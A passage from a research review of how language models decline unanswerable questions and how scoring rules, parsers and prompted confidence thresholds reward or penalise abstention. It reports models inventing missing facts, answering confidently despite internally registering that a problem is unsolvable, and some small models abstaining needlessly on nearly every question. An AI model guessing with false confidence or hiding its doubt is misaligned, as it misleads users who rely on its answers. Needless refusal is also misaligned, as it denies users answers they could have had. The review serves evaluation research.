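Recall fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models improve most. The researchers made some of the items in these subjects by removing everything before the final question from ordinary problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable problems, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

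The researchers suspect that the reward used in training is the cause. Reasoning models usually train on problems with a checkable answer, so they never get a reward for declining. Tülu 3, a family of open models released at several stages of training, fits this explanation. Its recall tended to rise during the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context, and fell after the stage that rewarded checkable answers.

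The reasoning models often produced working that expressed doubt, followed by a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally represent a problem as unsolvable without indicating this in the reply.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the source of this gap in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the model writes anything, they compare the logits of two possible first tokens:

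$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{answer}} - \ell_{\text{decline}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{decline}}$ is the highest logit of any token that begins a phrase like "I don't know", and $\ell_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest logit of any other token. The model leans towards answering when $\Delta$ is zero or more, and this matched its actual response 97.6% of the time. If we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, $\Delta$ is higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, so the models can partly tell the two apart. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

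Nguyen and colleagues traced the preference to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model's total. Components in the earlier layers push the model towards answering, and those in later layers push it towards declining, often too weakly. A small classifier using the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than $\Delta$, and declined needlessly 2.5 times less often. The measurement comes before the model writes any reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would have corrected the error.

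Later reasoning models can decline fairly reliably if the prompt states exactly when they should, as GPT-5 did in Kim and Jung's mathematics test. The default tests in *AbstentionBench* mostly lacked such instructions. The 24% loss is good evidence about two models from early 2025 and the training that produced them, but weaker evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

### How parsers treat a missing answer

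Before any of these measures can exist, a program called a parser has to decide what each reply means. A reply without an answer may be an abstention, a refusal (as on the hazardous questions in safety benchmarks) or an empty string from a model that ran out of tokens. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answerable four-option items right and 20 wrong, replies "I don't know" to 8, refuses 8 and returns nothing for 4. The results then depend on the parser's rule:

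| Rule for the 20 replies without an answer | Accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all as wrong answers | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Count all as abstentions | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Count "I don't know" as abstention, the rest as wrong | 60% | 92% | 65% |
| Count "I don't know" as abstention, discard the rest | 68% | 91% | 75% |
| Take the first option letter in the text, count empty replies as abstentions | 64% | 96% | 67% |

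(The last row assumes that a stray letter is right one time in four.) Scores on unanswerable items are even more sensitive to the rule. If the parser counts every missing answer as an abstention, a model that returns nothing will have a justified abstention rate of 100%.

Rath found that the last rule in the table, which takes the first A, B or C anywhere in a reply, would have invented up to 91% of the recorded answers for the worst-affected models, nearly all of them A. For example, a reply that began "A definite answer isn't possible" would count as a choice of option A. Rath's stricter parser could read at least 82% of the replies from every model he kept, and he excluded nine models because it could read fewer than half of theirs. Discarding unreadable replies avoids invented answers, but it can still inflate the score of a model whose replies are unreadable mainly on hard questions.

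Some replies are hard for any parser to classify. Wen and colleagues describe "partial abstention", in which a model responds that it can't answer and then gives a possible answer. A parser that searches for an option would record an answer, but a judge that checks for expressions of doubt could record an abstention.

Testers sometimes record an abstention when the model actually gave an answer. In one version of Abstain-QA, models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and Madhusudhan and colleagues changed any answer rated 3 or lower to "I Don't Know/None of the above". On an unanswerable question, this turns a low-confidence wrong answer into a correct abstention. *Second Guess* (2026) proposes asking each question again with "I don't know" added at a random position among the options, and counting any change of answer as an abstention, even a switch from one ordinary option to another. Both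 rules may help decide which answers to trust, but the resulting abstention rates don't show how often a model would decline on its own.

A language model used as a judge makes errors of its own. The judge in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies. If it made both kinds of error equally often, a true recall of $r$ would appear as

$$0.88r + 0.12(1-r) = 0.12 + 0.76r$$

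A fall from 60% to 40% would then look like one from 58% to 42%, so such errors would make differences between models look smaller than they are. But the sample contained only replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If the judge was more likely to miss abstentions in reasoning models' replies, some of those models' apparent loss of recall could be due to judging errors.

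## Which scoring rules reward declining at the right time?

A scoring rule combines a model's counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one number. Under plain accuracy, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model never gains by declining. To reward declining, a rule has to penalize wrong answers or give credit for abstentions.

### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and declining earns 0. If a test-taker's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score from giving it is

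$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is better than the zero for declining when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*, *t*. Solving for the penalty gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A designer who wants answers only from test-takers who are more than 75% sure should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Penalty (*L*) | Threshold (*t*) | Expected score from answering when 30% sure | Expected score from answering when 80% sure |
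|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | +0.22 | +0.78 |
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.07 | +0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −1.00 |

The classical penalty for a wrong answer in human exams, often called negative marking, is 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for an item with *k* options. It makes blind guessing neutral on average, but the confidence threshold for answering is only 1/*k*, so a test-taker with even a slight hunch has no reason to decline. On a four-option item, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and someone who is only 30% sure should still answer. With ten options, the penalty is a ninth of a point, and any confidence above 10% justifies an answer.

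The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one, which can't be determined from the test data. An *L* near zero might be reasonable for a trivia app, but a tool that suggests drug doses would need a much higher value.

### Three models and one set of items

Consider three hypothetical models that take the same 100 four-option items:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
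|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 | 39 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Score by accuracy | 70 | 60 | 39 |
| Score with the classical penalty (*L* = 1/3) | 60 | 56.7 | 38.7 |
| Score with *L* = 1 | 40 | 50 | 38 |
| Score with *L* = 3 | −20 | 30 | 36 |

Model A scores highest under accuracy and under the classical penalty, B scores highest when the penalty for an error is 1 point, and C scores highest when it is 3 points. With the 3-point penalty, A would have scored higher by declining every item.

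The lead changes where the threshold equals the accuracy of the extra answers. A gave 10 more right answers than B and 20 more wrong ones, so its extra answers were right a third of the time. A therefore beats B only if the threshold is below one third, which means a penalty below half a point. B gave 21 more right answers than C and 9 more wrong ones, so its extra answers were right 70% of the time, and it beats C only if the threshold is below 70%. At *L* = 3 the threshold is 75%, so B loses to C even though 86% of B's answers overall were right.

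None of these scores shows how well a model judges its own answers. A might be able to pick out 50 answers that are nearly always right, and might beat C at *L* = 3 if it declined the rest. To find out, a tester has to announce several penalties and see whether the model declines more as they rise. (Whether language models do this is the subject of the next section.)

### Giving credit for an abstention

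A designer can get the same incentives without deducting anything. If we add *L* to every item's score and divide by 1 + *L*, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention

$$\frac{0+L}{1+L} = t$$

So a penalty of 3 points is equivalent to giving 0.75 of a point for declining. Models A, B and C then score 70, 82.5 and 84 instead of −20, 30 and 36. Their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them stay the same. On exams too, according to the abstract of *Penalties in multiple-choice and true-false questions*, changing the penalty for wrong answers affects only the reward for unanswered questions.

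However, a model that declines every question scores 0 under the first form and 75 under the second, so anyone reporting the second form should also report coverage. People may also respond differently to the two forms. Sočan (2015) reports in *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* that Espinosa and Gardeazabal found that statistically equivalent versions of a penalty can lead risk-averse test-takers to different strategies.

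Examiners have invented many such rules. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 methods in 258 sources, some of them a century old. If a rule deducts *L* for a wrong answer and gives *c* for a blank, the threshold is (*L* + *c*)/(1 + *L*), which makes it easy to compare them:

| Right | Wrong | Blank | Answer when confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
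| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 1/*k* | 1/*k* |
| 1 | −1/(*k* − 1) | 0 | 1/*k* |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.7 | 85% |

The second and third rules are two forms of the same rule, although the review counts them separately. Another of the 21 rules, which its inventors named "fair penalty", gives 1 − 1/*k* points for a wrong answer, where *k* is the number of options, and nothing for a blank. A wrong answer on a five-option item earns 0.8 points, so nobody should decline.

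Depending on the scoring rule, a student who knows half the answers on a five-option test and guesses the rest has an expected score of anywhere from −60% to 92%, according to the review's calculations. Kanzow and colleagues recommend the simplest rule, which gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. They argue that penalties make scores depend on personality as well as knowledge, and that courts in some countries, such as Germany, may not accept them.

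That advice suits an exam meant only to measure what students know, but it is of little use for a test of when to decline. The review recommends a rule that gives no reward for leaving an item blank. Its calculations also assume that students answer every item, so they don't compare how well the rules reward leaving one blank at the right time.

### Rules that reward honest confidence

A fixed penalty reveals very little about a test-taker's confidence. One who declines at *L* = 1 may have been 45% sure or 5% sure. Other rules require test-takers to state their confidence, but they might then gain by exaggerating it.

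A scoring rule is *proper* if nobody can raise their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. It is *strictly proper* if every other report lowers the expected score. *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions* (Karlsson and Lunander, 2025) gives an example of a rule that is not proper. In a 1997 experiment, test-takers gained points equal to their stated confidence if they were right and lost the same number if they were wrong. Someone who was 60% sure and said so could expect 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 points. The same person could expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 points by claiming to be 100% sure.

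*Confidence-based marking* avoids this with three levels of confidence. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, describes the version he introduced for medical students in London:

| Confidence level | Right | Wrong | Expected score | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 1 | 0 | *p* | below 2/3 |
| 2 (middle) | 2 | −2 | 4*p* − 2 | between 2/3 and 4/5 |
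| 3 (high) | 3 | −6 | 9*p* − 6 | above 4/5 |

The switch points are where two expected scores are equal. Setting *p* = 4*p* − 2 gives *p* = 2/3, and setting 4*p* − 2 = 9*p* − 6 gives *p* = 4/5. The rule is proper, but it reveals only which of the three bands a test-taker's confidence falls in.

Certainty-based marking gives no reason to decline, because a wrong answer at the lowest confidence level loses no marks. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide from the widely used teaching platform Moodle, lists a "No Idea" reply that earns 0, but a low-confidence guess always scores at least as well. Low confidence serves the same purpose here as abstention does in other schemes, which is to warn the reader not to rely on the answer.

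Gardner-Medwin's students used the levels sensibly. In 107 practice sessions on true/false physiology questions, their answers were right 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range where that level is the best choice. The students had volunteered, and in four sessions students were seriously overconfident at level 3.

The *Brier score* asks for an exact probability. For a single answer with stated confidence *q*, the loss is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected loss is

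$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on what the test-taker reports, and the first is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the rule is strictly proper. With several options, the test-taker divides 100% among them and the tester adds up the squared errors.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The 100 hypothetical answers that illustrated expected calibration error had an error of 7 points and a Brier score of 0.209. A second model that was also right 68% of the time, but reported 68% confidence on every answer, would have a calibration error of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.218, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

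If a model reports probabilities, a tester can also work out whether it should have answered or declined each question at any threshold, without running the test again. This works only if the model would act on the confidence it reports.

Karlsson and Lunander wanted a strictly proper rule that students would find easier to grasp. Under theirs, a right answer earns exactly the stated confidence *x*. For honesty to be the best policy, the score *f*(*x*) for a wrong answer must fall at a rate of *x*/(1 − *x*). They also required an honest blind guess to earn zero on average, which gives

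$$f(x) = x + \ln(1-x) + \ln\frac{k}{k-1} - \frac{1}{k-1}$$

On a four-option item, a student who reports 60% confidence in an answer gains 0.60 points if it is right and loses 0.36 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the student gains 0.90 or loses 1.45. Under the formula, a wrong answer at 100% confidence would lose infinitely many points, so Karlsson and Lunander capped the loss at 5.

The researchers tried the rule on 126 statistics students with 20 questions each. On average, students who stated high confidence overrated themselves and those who stated low confidence underrated themselves. The researchers estimated that the median student lost about 1 point in total by misjudging their own confidence, but one student lost almost 42. A ranking by this rule therefore reflects how well students judge their confidence as well as what they know. Its correlation with the ranking the classical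 penalty would have produced was 0.83.

Even a proper rule encourages honesty only in people who want the highest expected score. Karlsson and Lunander awarded course credit by rank, with the most going to the top fifth of the class, so a student in the middle might have gained by gambling. They note that a pass mark could have a similar effect. A developer who cares only about coming first on a leaderboard would have the same incentive to gamble.

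### Partial knowledge

*Elimination scoring* asks test-takers to strike out the options they think are wrong. In the traditional version, each distractor struck out earns 1/(*k* − 1) of a point and striking out the key costs a full point. If an option has a probability *q* of being right, it is worth striking out when

$$\frac{1-q}{k-1} > q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{1}{k}$$

With four options, a test-taker should therefore strike out each one they consider less than 25% likely. Someone who strikes out Ag and Fe but can't choose between Au and Cu shows partial knowledge that neither a guess nor a blank would reveal.

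The penalty for striking out the key is essential. In *More "Oust The Incorrect"*, Xiao (1991) analysed a version in which striking out the key only reduces the item's score to zero. Someone who strikes out two of four options at random has an even chance of keeping the key and earning two thirds of the marks. Blind guessing therefore earns a third of the marks on average, compared with a quarter in an ordinary test. One of Xiao's remedies was to include items with no correct answer or several, so that test-takers can't assume exactly one option should remain.

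Traditional elimination scoring also raises marks, because it pays generously for partial knowledge. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tested a less generous version. A student who correctly strikes out *x* distractors, and leaves the key, earns

$$\frac{x}{(k-x)(k-1)}$$

This equals the student's expected score from guessing among the remaining options under the classical penalty, but the student gets it without having to guess. With two of four options left, for example, a guess has an expected score of ½ × 1 − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓, and the formula also gives ⅓.

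Vanderoost and colleagues compared the two rules in real exams taken by 683 medical students in Belgium. One year group took paediatrics with elimination scoring and gynaecology with the classical penalty, and the other did the reverse. After adjusting for grades, gender and exam date, the researchers found no significant difference in average scores, but students left fewer blanks under elimination scoring. In paediatrics, between 32% and 50% of students left at least one question blank under elimination scoring, compared with 71% to 82% under the penalty. The year groups were not random samples, although the pattern was the same in both courses. Presumably, many of the blanks under the penalty came from students who had partial knowledge but couldn't show it without risking a penalty.

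Under *answer-until-correct* scoring, test-takers find out when they are wrong and can try again. On a four-option item they earn 1 point for a correct answer on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth. Their best strategy is to try the options from most to least likely, so the rule elicits a ranking. It has no option to decline, and its guessing floor is high, since a test-taker who chooses blindly but never repeats an option averages 50%, however many options there are.

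To compare the scoring rules, suppose a test-taker is asked for gold's chemical symbol and gives Au a 60% chance of being right, Ag 30%, Fe 10% and Cu 0%.

| Rule | Best response | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Au | Au is the favourite |
| Classical penalty | Au | Au is the favourite, with a chance above 25% |
| Penalty of 3 points | Decline | No option has a chance above 75% |
| Confidence-based marking | Au, level 1 | Au is the favourite, with a chance below 67% |
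| Traditional elimination | Strike out Fe and Cu | Au and Ag each have a chance above 25% |
| Brier score | 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% | All four probabilities |
| Answer-until-correct | Au, then Ag, Fe and Cu | The order of the options |

Only the 3-point penalty leads this person to decline. The other rules record doubt in some other way or not at all.

### Penalties and willingness to take risks

All these calculations assume that test-takers care only about their average score. People who dislike risk may leave a question blank even when guessing would raise their score on average. Under the classical penalty, a student who has narrowed 12 four-option items down to two options each can expect to gain 4 points by guessing. An equally knowledgeable student who leaves those items blank gains nothing, so part of the difference between their scores reflects their willingness to take risks.

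Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing men and women. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* describes an experiment with practice questions from a history test used for American college admissions. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one, although the two groups didn't differ in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

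Evidence from Chile suggests that the effect matters outside the laboratory. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020) studies the national college entrance exam, which stopped penalising wrong answers. After the change, a large gender gap in skipped questions shrank. Gender gaps in performance also shrank, mainly among the strongest candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

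Giving credit for blanks doesn't avoid the problem. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel studied about 10,000 mathematics tests in which wrong answers always scored 0, but a blank earned a point on half of the questions. Women left more of those questions blank than men, which lowered their scores and rank. We would expect this result because the two forms are equivalent.

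There is much less evidence about a printed "don't know" option. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* cites eight years of medical exam results in which men did better than women on questions with the options "true", "false" and "abstain", while women did better on short written answers. The two formats differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the "abstain" option contributed.

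Other studies found little or no harm from penalties. Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in an economics exam taken by more than 500 Spanish students, and the penalties did not harm women. Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, studied a professional exam that cut the number of options per question, so that a blind guess broke even on average after the penalty. Women answered fewer questions than men, and the change removed this difference only among candidates who answered most of the exam.

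Whatever bias penalties introduce, they also remove some of the noise from lucky guesses. A column on the economics site VoxEU estimates, from a model of an admissions exam, that raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 point would add as much precision as lengthening the exam from 45 questions to 70. Differences in risk aversion hardly mattered in that model because the groups it compared began answering at almost the same confidence, 26% and 27%, so few questions fell between the two thresholds. In Sočan's simulation, when students could skip questions, scores with the classical penalty also tracked their knowledge more closely than the number of right answers did, even though the students varied in risk aversion.

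That reassurance may not apply to language models, which vary far more in how readily they answer, as GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral 7B did on Abstain-QA. This variation distorts a score meant to measure how much medicine a model knows, but a test of how often the model will give a doctor a wrong answer should reflect it.

### Thirty-one models under different rules

Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Check The Scoreboard*, tried six of these alternatives to accuracy on 31 language models. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects. Each rule had its own prompt explaining how to respond and how the scoring worked. The researchers then compared each ranking of the models with the ranking by accuracy. As a baseline, they also made small changes to the ordinary test. These are the rank correlations on ARC, where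 1 would mean an identical order:

| Change to the test | Correlation with the accuracy ranking |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Classical penalty, abstention allowed | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.86 |
| Answer-until-correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination without a penalty | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 0.80 |

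Confidence-based marking and the classical penalty changed the models' ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. The other four rules changed it more. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tied for first on ARC by accuracy but came 18th under elimination without a penalty.

Penalties may still matter despite the result for the classical penalty. At a threshold of 25%, a model that is right on most items gains almost nothing by abstaining, and if every model answered everything, the ranking would be the same as by accuracy. The experiment did not test penalties of 1 or 3 points, which reorder models A, B and C. The prompt also conflicted with the scoring, because it told models to "abstain if you are not confident" while the scoring rewarded answers at quite low confidence.

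The scores suggest that some models did worse because they accepted the invitation to abstain. Cohere's Command-R+ abstained more than any other model on all three benchmarks. It got 75.1% of the MMLU questions right on the ordinary test. With the same accuracy and no abstentions, it would have scored 66.8% under the penalty, but it scored 61.8%. GPT-5 rarely abstained and scored 92.0%, almost exactly the 91.7% it would have earned by answering everything. Rarely abstaining was a good strategy for GPT-5 under this rule, though it might lower its score under a stricter one.

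Some of the larger changes in rank may have little to do with the abilities the rules are meant to test. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got 96.6% of the ARC questions right but scored only 48.3% under the Brier rule, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored zero. Such low scores seem to come more from replies in the wrong format than from poor calibration. Leaving out GLM-4.6 alone raises the Brier rule's correlation, recalculated from the published ranks, from 0.86 to about 0.91, close to the effect of rewording the instructions. The prompt for this rule also didn't describe the squared penalty. Balepur and colleagues told models that more weight on the correct answer would earn a higher score, which could encourage a model to put all its weight on one answer.

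Answer-until-correct has a similar problem. Extra attempts can only add to a model's first-answer score, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was allowed them, falling from 36.4% to 29.1% on SuperGPQA. It may have given different first answers under the new prompt, or failed to produce usable replies. Some models also tended to repeat an answer after being told it was wrong. GPT-5 Nano changed its answer less often than any other model on ARC, while the stronger GPT models changed theirs readily. The rule therefore measures responsiveness to feedback as well as knowledge of which option is second best. All the results come from a single run of each test.

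Balepur and colleagues also tested which rule best predicts the models people like. They compared their rankings with those of LLM Arena, a site where users vote on models' replies. Answer-until-correct usually agreed best with the Arena ranking. In a follow-up on ARC with the GPT and open-weight models, its correlation with that ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for accuracy. A variant in which the model reviewed its own first answer reached 0.89. The researchers suggest that users value models that can correct themselves. But stronger models may be both better at revising answers and more popular for other reasons, and a difference of 0.07 across so few models is small. Answer-until-correct also requires much more input. On SuperGPQA, the median model processed about 46,000 input tokens under this rule, compared with 1,600 for the ordinary test.

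Agreement with the Arena is weak guidance for a designer who wants models to decline at the right time. Answer-until-correct never lets a model decline, so its agreement with the Arena can't show whether users prefer an honest "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

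## Do models follow the scoring rule they are given?

A penalty for wrong answers can change a test-taker's behaviour only if the test-taker is told about it. Exams usually print the rule on the first page, but most AI benchmarks don't mention one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the rule in the prompt, so that a model can answer only when its chance of being right justifies risking the penalty. Large models respond somewhat to such a rule, but small open models barely respond.

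### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The argument for the proposal is that plain accuracy rewards guessing, since a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. Developers use accuracy scores to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues argue that, over time, this favours models that guess and helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence.

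The later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It compares two OpenAI models when the prompt states no rule:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
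| Points per 100 questions with a 1-point penalty | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from answering more often. Under that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, so declining them had been sensible.

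The argument proves what the grading rewards, but not how strongly developers respond to that incentive. OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors have worked, released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower than the older o4-mini on this measure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a "fair" reply containing factual errors could earn 5 or 6. The sample is small, but developers often report scores on these benchmarks when they release a model.

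### Putting the threshold in the prompt

The 2025 preprint suggests adding an instruction to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then states the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), which is the break-even penalty derived in the previous section. For a threshold of 75%, the preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 points, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. An evaluator who copied the printed penalty would tell models to answer only when they are more than 75% confident, even though answering would raise their expected score whenever they are more than 67% confident.

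The 2026 version calls a question with a stated scoring rule an *open rubric*. Its experiments give credit for declining to answer, an equivalent form of the rule that the paper argues is easier to understand.

Stating the rule also makes comparisons fairer. The hypothetical models A, B and C each came first under a different penalty because each had a fixed level of caution. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can come first under all of them by guessing when there is no penalty and declining more often as it rises. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. Testers can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence.

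Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use a chatbot rarely tell it how sure it should be before answering. A model could follow stated confidence thresholds perfectly and still guess too often when users don't state one.

### Four frontier models

The 2026 version tests the proposal on four of the leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA. It also tests a simple way to reduce errors, the *consistency check*. The model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first one stands. Otherwise the reply becomes "I don't know". The table shows average points per question:

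| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with check | 1-point penalty, rule not stated | 1-point penalty, rule stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The models responded to the rule they were given. Stating the rule raised every model's score under the 1-point penalty by 3 to 20 points per 100 questions. With one exception, the models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose from 0 to 50%, 75% and 90%.

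The four models did not adjust enough to the scoring rule. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all of them scored below zero on the penalty scale and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at the 75% threshold means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the score alone can't establish that. A model can follow the rule exactly and still lose points because it wrongly believes it is 95% sure, and a model with accurate confidence can lose points by ignoring the rule.

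The consistency check lowered accuracy when no rule was stated, but raised scores at every stated penalty, including zero. The paper presents this as evidence that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. At zero penalty, however, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of two disagreeing answers instead of declining. The gain there shows that a second attempt helps a model guess, but doesn't test whether declining still lowers accuracy.

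### What following a threshold requires

Moon breaks the task into three requirements. The model must have the option to decline, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and act on how that estimate compares with the threshold.

Moon tested these requirements on 12 *checkpoints*, or saved versions, of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions were short factual ones without listed options, so the results may not carry over exactly to multiple choice. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, such as "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%". In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models declined the same 500 questions, with some larger models for comparison:

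| Model | No line: no threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% | With line: no threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
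| Phi-4 (14B) | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. The 91% rate alone therefore doesn't show that the models were following the 75% rule, because they would have abstained at almost the same rate with a 50% threshold.

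Abstention may have stayed flat with the line partly because it was already at 93%. But it didn't rise without the line either, when it had plenty of room to. Four other models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, declined to answer between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

The extra line both names a way to decline and restricts the reply to a short form. To see which mattered, Moon tried other wordings. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered the abstention rate at the 75% threshold from 20% to 9%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, raised it to 55%. Naming a way to decline therefore seems to matter more than restricting the reply's form. Two paraphrases of the same 75% rule produced rates of 35% and 10%, a much bigger difference than any change in the threshold made.

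### Checking for consistency across thresholds

Nobody can observe a model's belief about its chance of being right. But if that belief stays the same, some combinations of decisions are impossible for a model that follows the rule. Suppose that a model answers the same question under three thresholds:

| 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold | Belief that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
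| Answers | Answers | Answers | Above 90% |
| Answers | Answers | Declines | Between 75% and 90% |
| Answers | Declines | Declines | Between 50% and 75% |
| Declines | Declines | Declines | Below 50% |
| Declines | Answers | Answers | None |

In the last row, the model declines to answer when the rule requires 50% confidence but answers when it requires more. No fixed belief can justify both decisions. Moon applied this check at five thresholds, from 50% to 99%, without the extra line. The checkpoints made inconsistent combinations of decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, ranging from 1.4% to 40.1%.

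A model that always declines passes the check, so passing doesn't prove that a model follows the rule. Failing isn't conclusive either, because a stricter threshold in the prompt might change the model's belief, or small changes in wording might alter close decisions. The result also depends on what counts as declining. The grader, another language model, counted some replies as declining even though they never openly did so. When Moon counted only replies that declined in their first sentence, the rate of impossible combinations was 32% to 54% for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and at most 2.3% for the rest.

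With the extra line, no checkpoint made impossible combinations on more than 7.6% of questions. The models acted as if they were less than 50% sure of nearly everything. This was consistent but needlessly cautious, since their own judgements of their answers, once corrected, could pick out 46% of the questions, and on those they would be right 71% of the time.

### When the model is told its chance of being right

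A model might fail to follow a threshold only because it lacks a good estimate of whether its answer is correct. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated 70%, for example, the model should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one.

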